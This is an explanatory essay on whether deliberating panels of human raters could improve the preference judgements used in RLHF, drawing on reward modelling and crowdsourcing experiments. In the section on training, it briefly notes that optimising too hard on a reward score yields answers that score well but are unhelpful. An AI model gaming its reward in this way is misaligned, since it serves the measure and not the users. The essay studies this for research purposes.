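# Can deliberating rater panels improve the judgements used in human feedback for AI training?

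## How does human feedback train an AI, and what would a deliberating panel change?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Chatbot developers use it after a first stage of training in which the model learns to predict text. The model can then continue almost any passage, including rude, false and dangerous ones, but nothing in its training text shows which continuation a reader would find more useful. So people read the model's answers and pick the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they picked.

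The people who do this work are called raters ("annotators" or "labellers" in much of the literature), and they usually judge alone. In a deliberating panel, a small group of raters would instead exchange reasons about a case before anyone records a judgement. Whether panels would give better training data is an open question. Most of the relevant experiments come from economics, psychology and political science, and did not involve chatbots.

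### From one choice to a trained model

Suppose two families have pooled their money to buy ten hours of private tuition. Each hour would raise Ana's exam mark by three points and Ben's by one, and a parent asks a chatbot how to divide the hours. The model produces two responses. Response A gives all ten hours to Ana, for a total gain of 30 points. Response B gives five hours to each child, for a total of 20. A is the efficient answer: efficiency means the largest total benefit summed over everyone affected, whoever receives it. B is the equal answer, since equality means equal shares for everyone affected. (Equal shares of what is a fair question. To gain the same number of marks, Ben would need seven and a half hours and Ana two and a half, and the total would fall to 15.)

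A rater reads the request and both responses, then chooses the response they prefer. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, that developers collect choices partly because it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Some developers also ask how strong the preference is. Early work at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, used an eight-point scale with no middle point, but the researchers reduced each rating to a binary signal for training, so the signal did not include how strongly the rater felt or why.

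When several raters judge the same pair, the developer combines their choices, for instance by majority vote. Lambert's three-step outline of the procedure omits this, but *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) treats it as a separate step. This is the step a panel would most obviously change.

The developer then fits a reward model to many thousands of recorded choices. This is a second model, which gives each response a single score, r, and so predicts which of two responses people would prefer. The usual link between scores and choices is a statistical formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

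P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here exp(x) is the number e raised to the power x. When the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A one-point lead for A raises it to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If five raters compare the two tuition answers and three choose B, the best-fitting gap for that pair is the natural logarithm of 3/2, or about 0.41 in B's favour, which the formula converts to a 60% probability that a rater chooses B.

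The formula assumes that every response has one underlying strength and that a choice is a noisy measurement of the difference between two strengths. It has no term for who is choosing. If some raters always favour the larger total and others always favour the equal split, the reward model treats their consistent disagreement as random noise. Giving each response a single score also rules out circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), and that score has to cover honesty, tone, length and everything else a rater may have noticed. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert points out that real preferences change over time, depend on framing and can be circular. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that every recorded choice expresses a preference. Lambert's textbook nevertheless describes the formula as a useful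 approximation that often works well.

In the last step, the chatbot answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is an imperfect measure of what people want, and training too hard to raise it produces answers that score well but are unhelpful, so developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train directly on the raters' choices without a reward model, but they still depend on the same human judgements.

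This last step can lose minority preferences. A reward model that gives B a 60% chance of being preferred still scores B above A, and training then pushes the chatbot towards B in every conversation of this kind, not in six out of ten. The finished model may show little trace of the two raters out of five who preferred A. Coyne uses "majoritarian collapse" to mean failing to take minority preferences into account where ethics requires it.

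### People supply only part of the labels

According to Lambert, one human comparison in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while the same judgement from an AI model costs less than a cent. Developers therefore mix the two. The chip maker NVIDIA describes its training methods in unusual detail. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), its researchers trained a reward model on 82,000 pairs of responses. The mix included 10,000 examples from one public set of human judgements and 40,000 from a later one, HelpSteer3. The researchers also created pairs in which a stronger model wrote deliberately bad responses and a weaker model wrote good ones. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the company combined HelpSteer3 with synthetic safety data and choices by visitors to Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses that mix.

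Other developers collect no new human judgements. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes its training as RLHF but takes the scores from an existing, publicly available reward model. Lambert writes that nobody outside the leading companies knows the exact balance of human and AI labels used to train their latest models.

As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human labels as high in noise and low in bias, and AI labels as the reverse. Some researchers therefore send the difficult cases to people and leave the rest to an AI model. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) similarly uses a small set of high-quality human labels alongside a large set of unreliable AI ones. In one simulation, the researchers flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate the AI labels. If this approach spreads, developers will ask people for fewer judgements, on harder cases, and each judgement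 will matter more. Having several people discuss each comparison seems much easier to justify in those cases than across 82,000 pairs.

A panel's reasons may not reach the chatbot, even if its verdicts do. The newer NVIDIA recipes replace the Bradley-Terry reward model with a generative one, which writes out the strengths and weaknesses of each response before it gives scores and a ranking. But the training signal in *Nemotron 3 Nano* compares the predicted rankings and helpfulness scores with the recorded ones, so if five people discussed Ana and Ben, the recipe would use only the scores and ranking they settled on.

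### Where a panel could enter

A panel could write the guidelines that raters follow. Before raters start work, the developer and the raters' employer agree on these guidelines, which Lambert describes as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. In a typical contract of about six weeks, the first weeks go largely on calibration, and teams expect to discard more of the early data than the later data. Raters could spend part of that time discussing sample cases and drafting rules, such as whether "equal" means equal hours or equal gains in marks, and then go back to judging alone. One discussion would then shape thousands of comparisons. It could also shape AI labels, because in Anthropic's "constitutional" method an AI model judges responses against written principles. A few developers have already let groups of outsiders write such principles. The main weakness of this approach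 is that people can agree on the wording of a rule and still apply it differently.

A panel could also judge single comparisons. Each member reads the prompt and the two responses and records a private judgement. After the members discuss the comparison, the developer can ask each of them for a second private judgement, or ask the group for one collective judgement, by consensus or by vote. If the members still split three to two for B, five separate labels preserve the 60%, while a single verdict of "B" loses that information. With only the verdict, the formula has no best-fitting gap for that pair, because a wider gap always fits better until other comparisons in the data pull it back. Recording only verdicts would therefore train the reward model to be more certain than the panel was.

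Discussion might also change which responses win. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on variation among raters, notes from earlier research that pairwise choices tend to favour assertive or rhetorically striking answers. A panel member might point out that the confident answer is bluster, but the most confident member might just as easily persuade the others.

The cheapest arrangement is probably to keep raters working alone and send a panel only the cases on which they disagree. There would be many such cases. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025), citing earlier work, gives agreement rates of 76% for raters at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and 63% at Anthropic. The companies chose their raters differently, so the figures can't be used to rank them, but raters choosing at random between two options would agree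 50% of the time. Both companies already had a way to discuss hard cases. OpenAI's researchers answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, and Anthropic's kept a channel on the messaging service Slack. Those conversations were at least partly between raters and the people who had hired them, so they were quite different from a panel of equals. Disputed cases also include both slips of attention and real differences of value, and there is no reason to expect discussion to affect both in the same way.

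### What would count as an improvement

Whether any of this makes the judgements better depends on what the judgements are for. Coyne's paper distinguishes three purposes that developers tend to conflate. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to look at. They may give evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may exercise authority, so that their choice binds the designers because of who the raters are, just as a vote binds people who think the majority is mistaken. The last column of the table applies Coyne's scheme to panels.

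| Role of the raters | Coyne's example of a task | Who should judge | What a better panel would achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | People likely to judge as the designers would | Verdicts that match the designers' own more often |
| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dosage correct? | People with relevant knowledge | Verdicts that are true more often |
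| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | A representative sample, or people who read the community well | A closer estimate of how the community divides |
| Authority | Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | A random, representative group | A decision that the outvoted have reason to accept |

Under extension, where raters apply the designers' judgement on their behalf, asking a designer is quicker than convening a panel. Five raters deliberating may notice that one of them misread the instructions, but they may equally persuade one another of a reading the designers never intended, which the designers would have every right to overrule.

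When raters give evidence about facts, a deliberating panel should be compared with several raters who work separately, because comparing it with a single rater would overstate its benefit. If five raters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a simple majority of them is right about 84% of the time. This is the reasoning behind Condorcet's jury theorem. A panel of five such raters therefore has to be right more than 84% of the time to show that discussion helps. Discussion lets members share information that the others did not have, but it also makes their errors less independent, and the 84% figure assumes independence.

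Gathering evidence about a community's views is closer to polling. If a panel argues until everyone agrees, the developer can't learn from its verdict what proportion of people held each view. Private judgements collected after the discussion do give a proportion, but it reflects what people think after hearing each other's arguments, which the wider community has not done.

Discussion seems to fit best when raters are treated as having authority. Coyne compares such raters to a "mini-legislature" and advises against checking their work by how far they agree with one another or with the designers' answers. One objection is that the company writes the questions and pays the raters, so they can hardly have authority over it. Coyne replies that governments also set up agencies that work at arm's length from them. That seems right, but only if the company doesn't interfere with the raters' decisions.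 A company that advertises its panel's independence while quietly retaining control is doing something close to what Coyne calls "responsibility laundering".

The tuition case contains more than one of these tasks. Whether an hour adds three points to Ana's mark is a factual question, which a panel could answer more or less accurately. But reasonable people persistently disagree about how to divide the hours, and no independent standard settles the matter. In such cases, Coyne allows extension or authority but not evidence. So if discussion moved raters from the equal split to the larger total, that would not show they had become more accurate. It would be an improvement only for a developer who had already decided on efficiency or who accepted the group's right to decide.

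### Accountability, and two words to watch

Raters might also judge differently if they had to answer for their choices. Accountability is the expectation of having to justify a judgement to someone who can reward or penalise the judge. Suppose Ana and Ben are affected parties, meaning they bear the consequences of a rater's judgement. If the rater knows that they will read her reasons and then decide whether she gets a bonus, she is accountable to them. A stranger who reads the same reasons but cannot reward or penalise her is only an observer.

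Ordinary raters have no stake in how the hours are divided, but they do answer to the researchers who recruit them. Coyne recounts that when OpenAI recruited raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it counted against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. If raters also had to answer to Ana and Ben, they would have to satisfy two groups that may want different things.

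Research on these questions uses "equity" in two senses. In many papers it means equality, which here is five hours each. In others it means proportional equity, where shares match contributions. If Ben's family had paid four fifths of the cost, Ben would get eight hours. A finding that groups "prefer equity" could therefore support either division.

"Deliberation" is ambiguous too. It can mean group discussion, in which people exchange reasons, or individual reflection, in which a person thinks for longer or writes out reasons alone. Panel members do both, because discussing a case also gives them more time to think about it. To show that the discussion itself improves judgements, an experiment has to compare the panel with raters who spend the same extra time on the case alone.

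## Does discussion make raters more accurate when there is a right answer?

Discussion makes raters more accurate on some difficult labelling tasks, though part of the gain comes from thinking about the case for longer. The clearest evidence is from crowdsourcing, where researchers pay people online to label data. When a task has an answer key, researchers can count how many workers move towards the right answer after discussion and how many move away from it.

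### Reading someone else's argument

*MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) asked workers whether a sentence shows that a person has lived in a place. One sentence mentioned Botswana's president, Ian Khama, criticising Robert Mugabe. The right answer is that it shows Khama has lived in Botswana, because the guidelines count anyone who has held national office as having lived in that country, although working somewhere is not enough. A careful worker who forgets one of these rules will get the answer wrong.

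Each worker gave an answer, and some also wrote a justification, which the system stored. A later worker who chose the opposite answer then read that justification and could switch. The workers never spoke to each other, and the one who wrote the justification had usually left by then and couldn't reply.

In one experiment, 51 workers who only gave answers were right 59% of the time. Another 116 justified their answers and then read opposing arguments. They were right 66% of the time before reading the arguments and 71% after. Writing a justification apparently made people more careful, so the arguments themselves account for five of the twelve points between the groups. The researchers had also taken those arguments from the most accurate workers in an earlier run, which a real panel cannot do.

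Drapeau and colleagues then compared the full MicroTalk system with voting at equal cost, using simulations that drew on real workers' answers. A simple majority vote was right 58% of the time. Weighting each worker's votes by their estimated reliability, using a statistical method called expectation maximisation, raised this to 64%. The best version of MicroTalk reached 84%. It used the same weighting and kept only workers whose justifications scored as complex on a readability formula.

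Voting did poorly because people got the same sentences wrong, and extra votes mostly repeated their mistakes. If 25 workers were each right 58% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority of them would be right about 79% of the time. The simulated budget paid for nearly that many answers, yet voting stopped improving after three or four workers.

The researchers picked twenty of the hardest sentences, so the gain would probably be smaller on ordinary ones. Their description also suggests that the right answer was "yes" for all twenty. If so, anything that made workers more likely to say "yes" would have raised their accuracy, even if their reasoning had not improved.

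### Arguing with a live partner

*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) replaced the stored argument with a live chat. Workers first answered every question alone. The software then paired workers who had given different answers to the same question, and they typed messages until they agreed or gave up. Each could then change their answer. Workers could discuss the same question again, but only with a new partner.

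On 23 sentences, including the 20 from MicroTalk, live discussion raised workers' average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for a rebuilt version of MicroTalk. The groups were small, with 38 people in the discussion condition and 12 in the MicroTalk condition. A discussion took 225 seconds of a worker's time on average, while reading a stored argument took 14. No comparison group spent 225 seconds thinking alone, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from talking.

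The second task was a word puzzle based on the board game Codenames. In a training example, workers had to choose between "business", "card" and "knot". The answer had to be related to "suit" or "tie" but not to "corporation" or "speed". "Business" is too close to "corporation", and a knot is a unit of speed, so the answer is "card". Twelve workers answered seven puzzles, each with seven to ten options, and discussion raised their accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%. These percentages are consistent with 56 right answers out of 84 before discussion and 83 after.

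This is the largest gain in any of these experiments, but the puzzle had no comparison group. Voting would probably have improved on 66.7% too. If eleven workers were each right two thirds of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 88% of the time. For the sentences, Chen and colleagues relied on MicroTalk's finding that voting levels off at about 65%. They also combined their own workers' final answers by expectation maximisation, which was more accurate than one-shot argument at any budget they simulated.

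Workers then answered a few more sentence questions alone. Those who had discussed earlier sentences scored 73.9%, against 66.7% for workers who had seen no arguments, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Discussion or a second look?

Schaekermann and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, came closer to separating the effect of discussion from the effect of a second look. They used similar sentences and put workers who disagreed into chats of two or three. Another 24 workers reconsidered their answers without discussion, and 26 did so after seeing who had disagreed with them. Only the workers who talked improved significantly, on a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. This is good evidence for discussion, although the two comparison groups were small.

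A later analysis of the same data found a much smaller effect. In *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025) report that accuracy on 21 sentences with known answers rose only from 47.16% to 48.86%. Their count included some answers that needed no discussion because the workers hardly disagreed, which would dilute any effect. Both results could be right, because discussion may help in the cases people discuss but do little for the dataset as a whole.

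Khadar and colleagues also had workers talk to a chatbot instead of another person. They told it to question people's reasoning Socratically and to bring in no outside facts. Accuracy on the same 21 sentences rose from 53.52% to 64.79% (from 38 to 46 right answers out of 71). These were different workers on a different platform, so the results don't allow a fair comparison between people and chatbots. But the gain fits the MicroTalk finding that people improve when they have to defend an answer, even if nobody offers them a new fact. Workers also became much more confident, with the share of answers they were "very sure" of rising from 58% to 85% across this task and a second one on sarcasm.

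### How many independent votes is a panel worth?

Combining votes helps less when raters share their mistakes, and a short calculation shows how much less.

Suppose n raters each make errors with variance σ², a measure of how widely the errors are spread. Let r be the correlation between any two raters' errors. When r = 0 the errors are unrelated, and when r = 1 everyone makes the same error. The variance of the raters' average is then:

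Var(average) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

The first term in the square brackets comes from each rater's own errors. The second comes from the n(n − 1) ways of pairing one rater with another. If k raters were fully independent, the variance of their average would be σ²/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the effective number of independent votes:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

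For five raters with r = 0.5, this is 5/3, or about 1.7.

| Correlation between errors (r) | Value of 5 raters | Value of 15 raters | Most that any number of raters can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 15 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |

The last column is 1/r, the value that k approaches as n grows. At r = 0.5, a thousand raters are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

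The formula describes averages, such as the share of raters who choose response A. The chance that a majority is right also depends on how raters come to share errors, so the formula doesn't give it directly. In the earlier example, five raters are each right 70% of the time. If they all copy one member on a random half of the comparisons and vote independently on the other half, r is 0.5 and their majority is right about 77% of the time, compared with 84% if they always vote independently. Discussion would have to raise each rater's accuracy from 70% to about 76% to make up the difference.

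But raters who have never met can also make correlated errors. MicroTalk's voters worked separately, and their majority was still no more accurate than a typical individual. On questions like those, discussion can't make raters' errors much more correlated than they already are.

### Why research on crowds seems to disagree

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 people to estimate the answers to factual questions. Participants could revise their estimates after learning what others had answered, but they didn't discuss the questions. The estimates moved closer together without becoming more accurate as a group, and the true value tended to end up near the edge of their range. Suppose the right answer is 300 and five estimates run from 150 to 400. If they converge to between 180 and 290, someone who saw only the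 revised estimates would wrongly conclude that 300 was too high. Participants also became more confident, despite the lack of any gain in accuracy.

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, found that discussion could make estimates more accurate. At a live event, 5,180 people wrote down answers to eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them. Afterwards, everyone answered all eight questions again alone. The main analysis used the 280 groups with complete data, or 1,400 people. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49.2% less error than the average of all 1,400 initial estimates.

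Four groups' agreed answers could beat the average of 1,400 individual estimates because they were less biased than the average of their members' initial estimates. Bias here means error that the crowd has in common, so adding more estimates of the same kind can't remove it. It makes up most of the error in an average of 1,400 estimates, because the random errors have almost entirely cancelled. Answering a second time doesn't explain the improvement, since the crowd's error fell by less than 3% on the questions that nobody discussed.

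Navajas and colleagues found that answers within each group moved closer together, as Lorenz and colleagues had warned. But the groups moved further apart, so their errors could still cancel. Averaging revised answers from people in different groups gave an error 26% lower than averaging the same number of answers from fewer groups. The average of five revised answers, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of the whole crowd's initial answers.

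One group's answer was no more accurate than the average of five independent estimates, and two groups did no better than ten independent people. Discussion improved accuracy only with three or more groups. A developer who sends each comparison to a single panel might therefore gain nothing over using five separate raters. This result may not carry over to AI training, though, because estimating a height is quite different from choosing between two responses, and the groups had only one minute to discuss.

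The two experiments also differed in what people exchanged. Lorenz and colleagues gave participants other people's numbers, whereas the groups at the live event could give reasons. Navajas and colleagues repeated their experiment with 100 people in a laboratory and asked how the groups had reached agreement. "We shared arguments and reasoned together" scored 7.7 out of 10, well above the score for averaging the estimates. People may not describe their own discussions accurately, but the live crowd's results also suggest that the groups did more than average. Their answers were more accurate than those from any of the seven simple rules the researchers tried for combining the initial estimates, such as taking the median or following the most confident member.

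*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) describes a simulation in which people's estimates drift at random and influence one another. Whether this influence helped or harmed the crowd depended on how varied and accurate the initial estimates were.

### Arguments that can be checked

Discussion works best when someone has a reason that the others can recognise as correct once they hear it. According to *To make better decisions find people to argue with*, an article from the innovation foundation Nesta, most people fail tricky reasoning problems alone, but groups who talk soon agree on the right answer. In the word puzzle, for example, a worker who has overlooked that a knot is a unit of speed needs only one sentence from a partner to see the mistake. Similarly, in the sentence task, a partner can point to the written rule about national office.

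When nobody can show which answer is right, the more persuasive argument may win even if it is wrong. In an early version of MicroTalk, almost as many workers switched from a right answer to a wrong one after reading a bad argument as switched from wrong to right after reading a good one. Drapeau and colleagues later tested arguments they had written themselves. Workers changed their answers 46% of the time after reading these, compared with 20% after reading other workers' arguments, but the changes were no more likely to be towards the right answer. In the experiment by Schaekermann and colleagues, groups that felt they lacked the expertise for a case were more likely to agree on the wrong answer.

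Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied a task much closer to rating AI responses. Two copies of an AI model argued for opposite claims about a scientific or technological development, and judges decided which claim was true. The study included 507 people. Individual human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. The researchers also tried several ways of combining judgements, including discussion. For people, the most accurate was weighted voting, where some votes count for more than others, which raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

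Carro and colleagues ran discussions in panels of people and panels of AI models. In panels that were not diverse, outnumbered judges switched to the majority's view more often when they were right than when they were wrong. This held even when the judges who were right had been more confident at the start. In diverse panels, outnumbered judges switched more often when they were wrong.

The same distinction could arise when raters compare two responses that recommend different doses of a medicine. If one member can show the others the correct dose in the official leaflet, that should be enough to persuade even four mistaken colleagues. Without anything to consult, the member who is right can only assert the answer, as the others can. Giving panels reference material may therefore matter more than giving them extra time, though none of these experiments tested that directly. Labels with no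 agreed right answer raise a different problem.

### Why raters should vote before they talk

Suppose all five members of a panel favour response A after discussion. They may have agreed from the start, in which case the verdict reflects five separate judgements. Or four of them may have preferred B until the fifth persuaded them, in which case it depends heavily on one person's argument. The developer can't tell which happened unless the members recorded private judgements before the discussion.

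To check how discussion affects the panel, the developer needs the votes from both before and after it. On test comparisons with known answers, the developer can count how many members switched from wrong to right and how many switched from right to wrong. The developer can also measure r before and after discussion. If r rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and accuracy stays the same, the panel has gone from 3.6 effective votes to 1.7, and it would be better to use the votes from before discussion.

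Early votes also show which cases raters disagree on. MicroTalk and Cicero both used these votes to give workers an opposing argument or a partner only when answers differed. But when every rater makes the same mistake, the case never reaches a discussion. A developer could catch some of these errors by also sending panels a random sample of unanimous cases.

Asking raters to vote again privately after the discussion also seems worthwhile. In the experiment by Navajas and colleagues, averaging people's revised private estimates was generally more accurate than averaging the answers their groups had agreed on, although the result varied from question to question.

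## What does discussion do to disagreement when there is no agreed right answer?

Discussion settles some disagreements between raters, but it is less likely to settle those that raters attribute to personal taste, vague definitions or conflicting evidence. It is harder to tell whether the settled cases have better labels, because without an answer key researchers usually measure agreement, and raters can come to agree for reasons that have little to do with quality.

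### Why raters disagree

Suppose five raters compare the two tuition answers, and three choose the equal split while two choose to give Ana all ten hours. They may disagree because the case is unclear. If the parent hasn't mentioned whether Ben is about to fail, one rater may assume that he needs the help and another that he doesn't. The instructions may be unclear too. If they ask for the more "helpful" answer, one rater may look for the more informative answer and another for the more considerate one. Or the raters may understand everything the same way but have different values. Some may have no view and pick an answer only because the task requires one.

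Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers underestimate this last possibility. They separate "non-attitudes", where the rater has no preference, from "constructed preferences", which a rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out. In PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, they found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same exchange differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, an answer that a reader could see as either balanced or evasive. The researchers picked these cases because the scores differed, so the cases don't show how common the problem is.

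A second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a better idea of how consistent individual raters are. It contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, a rater's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. But a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, so some raters may have been responding to real differences.

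### Does removing inconsistent raters change the labels?

The paper's best-known result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. In the appendix, the researchers describe the simulation behind this result but report counts instead of the percentage. For each request, they repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote, with 50 as the cut-off for "harmful". Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. Seventeen flips would be 18.6% of about 91 requests, but the appendix doesn't include the total.

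"Inconsistent" also has an unusual meaning in this analysis, in which no one rated a request twice. The researchers grouped requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They compared this with the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. By this measure, a rater who gives 5 to one privacy request and 90 to another looks inconsistent, even if the second is far more dangerous.

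The more consistent half of the raters also gave higher harm scores, by 13.2 points on average. Keeping only those raters would therefore make the labels stricter and perhaps less noisy. Ghafouri and colleagues found that a rater's age, politics and other characteristics predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't avoid the problem by recruiting different people. They leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

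### Would the same rater choose the same answer again?

A small retest measures consistency more directly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal details about them. Three days later, ten of these people repeated 75 of the comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 (68%).

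When people had first called an answer "much better", they chose it again 73.9% of the time (34 of 46), compared with 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better". The difference is plausible, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance. These people were judging answers to their own questions, so not knowing what the asker wanted can hardly explain why they changed their minds.

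A simple model shows what this means for disagreement between raters. Suppose a rater picks her favoured answer with probability p each time, independently of what she chose before. Leaving ties aside, the probability that she makes the same choice twice is:

P(same choice twice) = p² + (1 − p)²

A rater who picks one of two answers 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, will repeat their own earlier choice in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Two different raters who both favour that answer at the same rate will also agree in only 68% of cases, even though they have no difference of values. Lodoen and Orchard give agreement rates in the same range, 76% for raters at OpenAI and 63% for raters at Anthropic. The tasks were different, so this doesn't prove that those raters shared the same values, but some of their apparent disagreement may come from raters being inconsistent in their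 own choices.

Some panel members would therefore switch answers after a discussion even if nobody had said anything persuasive. This is another reason to compare panels with raters who judge the same cases twice without discussing them.

### Which disagreements does discussion settle?

Schaekermann and colleagues found that discussion improved accuracy on factual sentences. They also asked workers to decide whether Amazon product reviews were sarcastic, a task without a reliable answer key. They chose 40 reviews on which five earlier raters had split three to two.

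Across both tasks, 316 people took part in the discussion condition. The software put them into groups of three, with one member disagreeing with the other two. Each group discussed its case by text in two rounds, an hour apart, and then each member privately chose a label again or marked the case "irresolvable". Some people dropped out, which left 308 usable groups, a third of them with only two members. A disagreement counted as resolved only if everyone in the group ended up with the same label.

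After the discussion, workers chose from a list of reasons why they had disagreed. Groups that blamed personal taste were much less likely to have resolved the case. In the researchers' statistical model, if every member gave this reason, the odds of resolution were about a ninth of those in a similar group where nobody did. The equivalent figure was a little under a quarter each for vague definitions and contradictory evidence in the text. These figures may exaggerate the effect of subjectivity, because people gave their reasons after talking, and those who had failed to persuade one another may have decided for that reason that it was a matter of taste.

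Groups were no less likely to resolve sarcasm cases than factual ones, so a developer can't assume that discussion is pointless whenever a task is subjective. Before the discussion, workers predicted which reviews would cause disagreement about sarcasm no better than chance, although they did better than chance on the factual sentences. This is another reason to collect separate votes before discussion.

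Groups in which one person wrote most of the messages resolved more cases than groups whose members wrote similar amounts. When they agreed on a case with a known answer, they were also more likely to be right, so the talkative members may not have simply worn the others down. Perhaps one member had a clear argument and the others saw no need to add to it.

Groups that began split two to one agreed on the original majority's label about half the time. Otherwise, they stayed split or agreed on the minority's label. Schaekermann and colleagues take this as a sign that their procedure discouraged groupthink, but there is no reason to think that a group free of social pressure would side with its majority exactly half the time. The workers also had a financial reason to agree, because the researchers offered each of them 50 cents for every case in which the whole group chose the expert answer.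 The researchers eventually paid this bonus to all groups that agreed on a label.

### Can a few people write rules for everyone else?

A discussion can also influence raters who took no part in it. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) paid 40 crowdworkers to discuss, in groups of two or three, how similar two words were or how toxic a comment was. Each group had to propose a guideline that would prevent similar disagreements. The researchers merged the duplicates, leaving six guidelines for the word task and five for the toxicity task. One was that opposites such as "light" and "dark" count as similar, and another was that criticism of policies, as opposed to people, isn't toxic.

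Other workers then each judged ten items from a set of either 50 word pairs or 50 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. For each task, 25 people used the original instructions, 25 used the new guidelines, and 25 received extra context, such as the comment being answered.

Raters marked a range of acceptable scores instead of a single point, and a wide range meant that the rater was unsure. To measure agreement, Chen and Zhang calculated how much of one rater's range another rater's range covered, then subtracted the overlap expected by chance. The subtraction stops raters from appearing to agree merely because they are all unsure. For example, suppose one rater marks 0.2 to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another marks 0.3 to 0.6. The second range covers half of the first. It takes up 0.3 of the scale, so the expected overlap is 0.3 and the agreement score is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If the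 second rater had marked 0.6 to 0.9, the score would be −0.3.

On the most disputed tenth of items, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments. Across all items, they made no significant difference, and average disagreement rose slightly.

The most disputed tenth of 50 items is only five items per task. Disagreement on those items would also tend to fall with new raters even without guidelines, because some of the original disagreement was due to chance. The people who received extra context are a partial check on this, since they were also new raters and their disagreement on these items did not fall significantly. So the guidelines probably helped with the most disputed items. But nobody tested guidelines written by one person working alone, so the experiment can't show whether discussion produced better rules.

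On the most disputed word pairs, raters with the guidelines also marked wider ranges. Chen and Zhang suggest that the guidelines made people notice other ways words can be similar, so they became less sure of their first answer. That could be an improvement if, for example, one rater is certain that the equal split is better, another is certain that the larger total is, and both come to see that the choice is close. A forced choice between two answers would not record this change.

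Raters who follow the toxicity guideline about policies will agree more often, but only two or three crowdworkers wrote it, and people targeted by the comments it covers might reject it. Raters who all accept that demeaning comments are toxic may also still disagree about which comments are demeaning.

### Ten weeks of meetings

In *Annotator in the Loop*, Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) had raters discuss their work repeatedly rather than just once. They hired two groups of four raters through a staffing agency, although the paper's abstract gives the total as seven. The raters worked 17 hours a week for ten weeks and labelled 11,973 comments from news websites for qualities such as curiosity, compassion and moral outrage. They began with three 90-minute training sessions, in which they discussed examples and helped to refine the definitions. They then labelled comments alone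 and met a researcher every week to discuss difficult cases.

The researchers compared agreement among the hired raters with agreement among crowdworkers who had labelled similar data earlier, without meetings. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Averaged over five qualities, alpha was 0.248 higher for the hired raters. The largest difference was for curiosity, where alpha was 0.193 for the crowdworkers and 0.625 for the hired raters.

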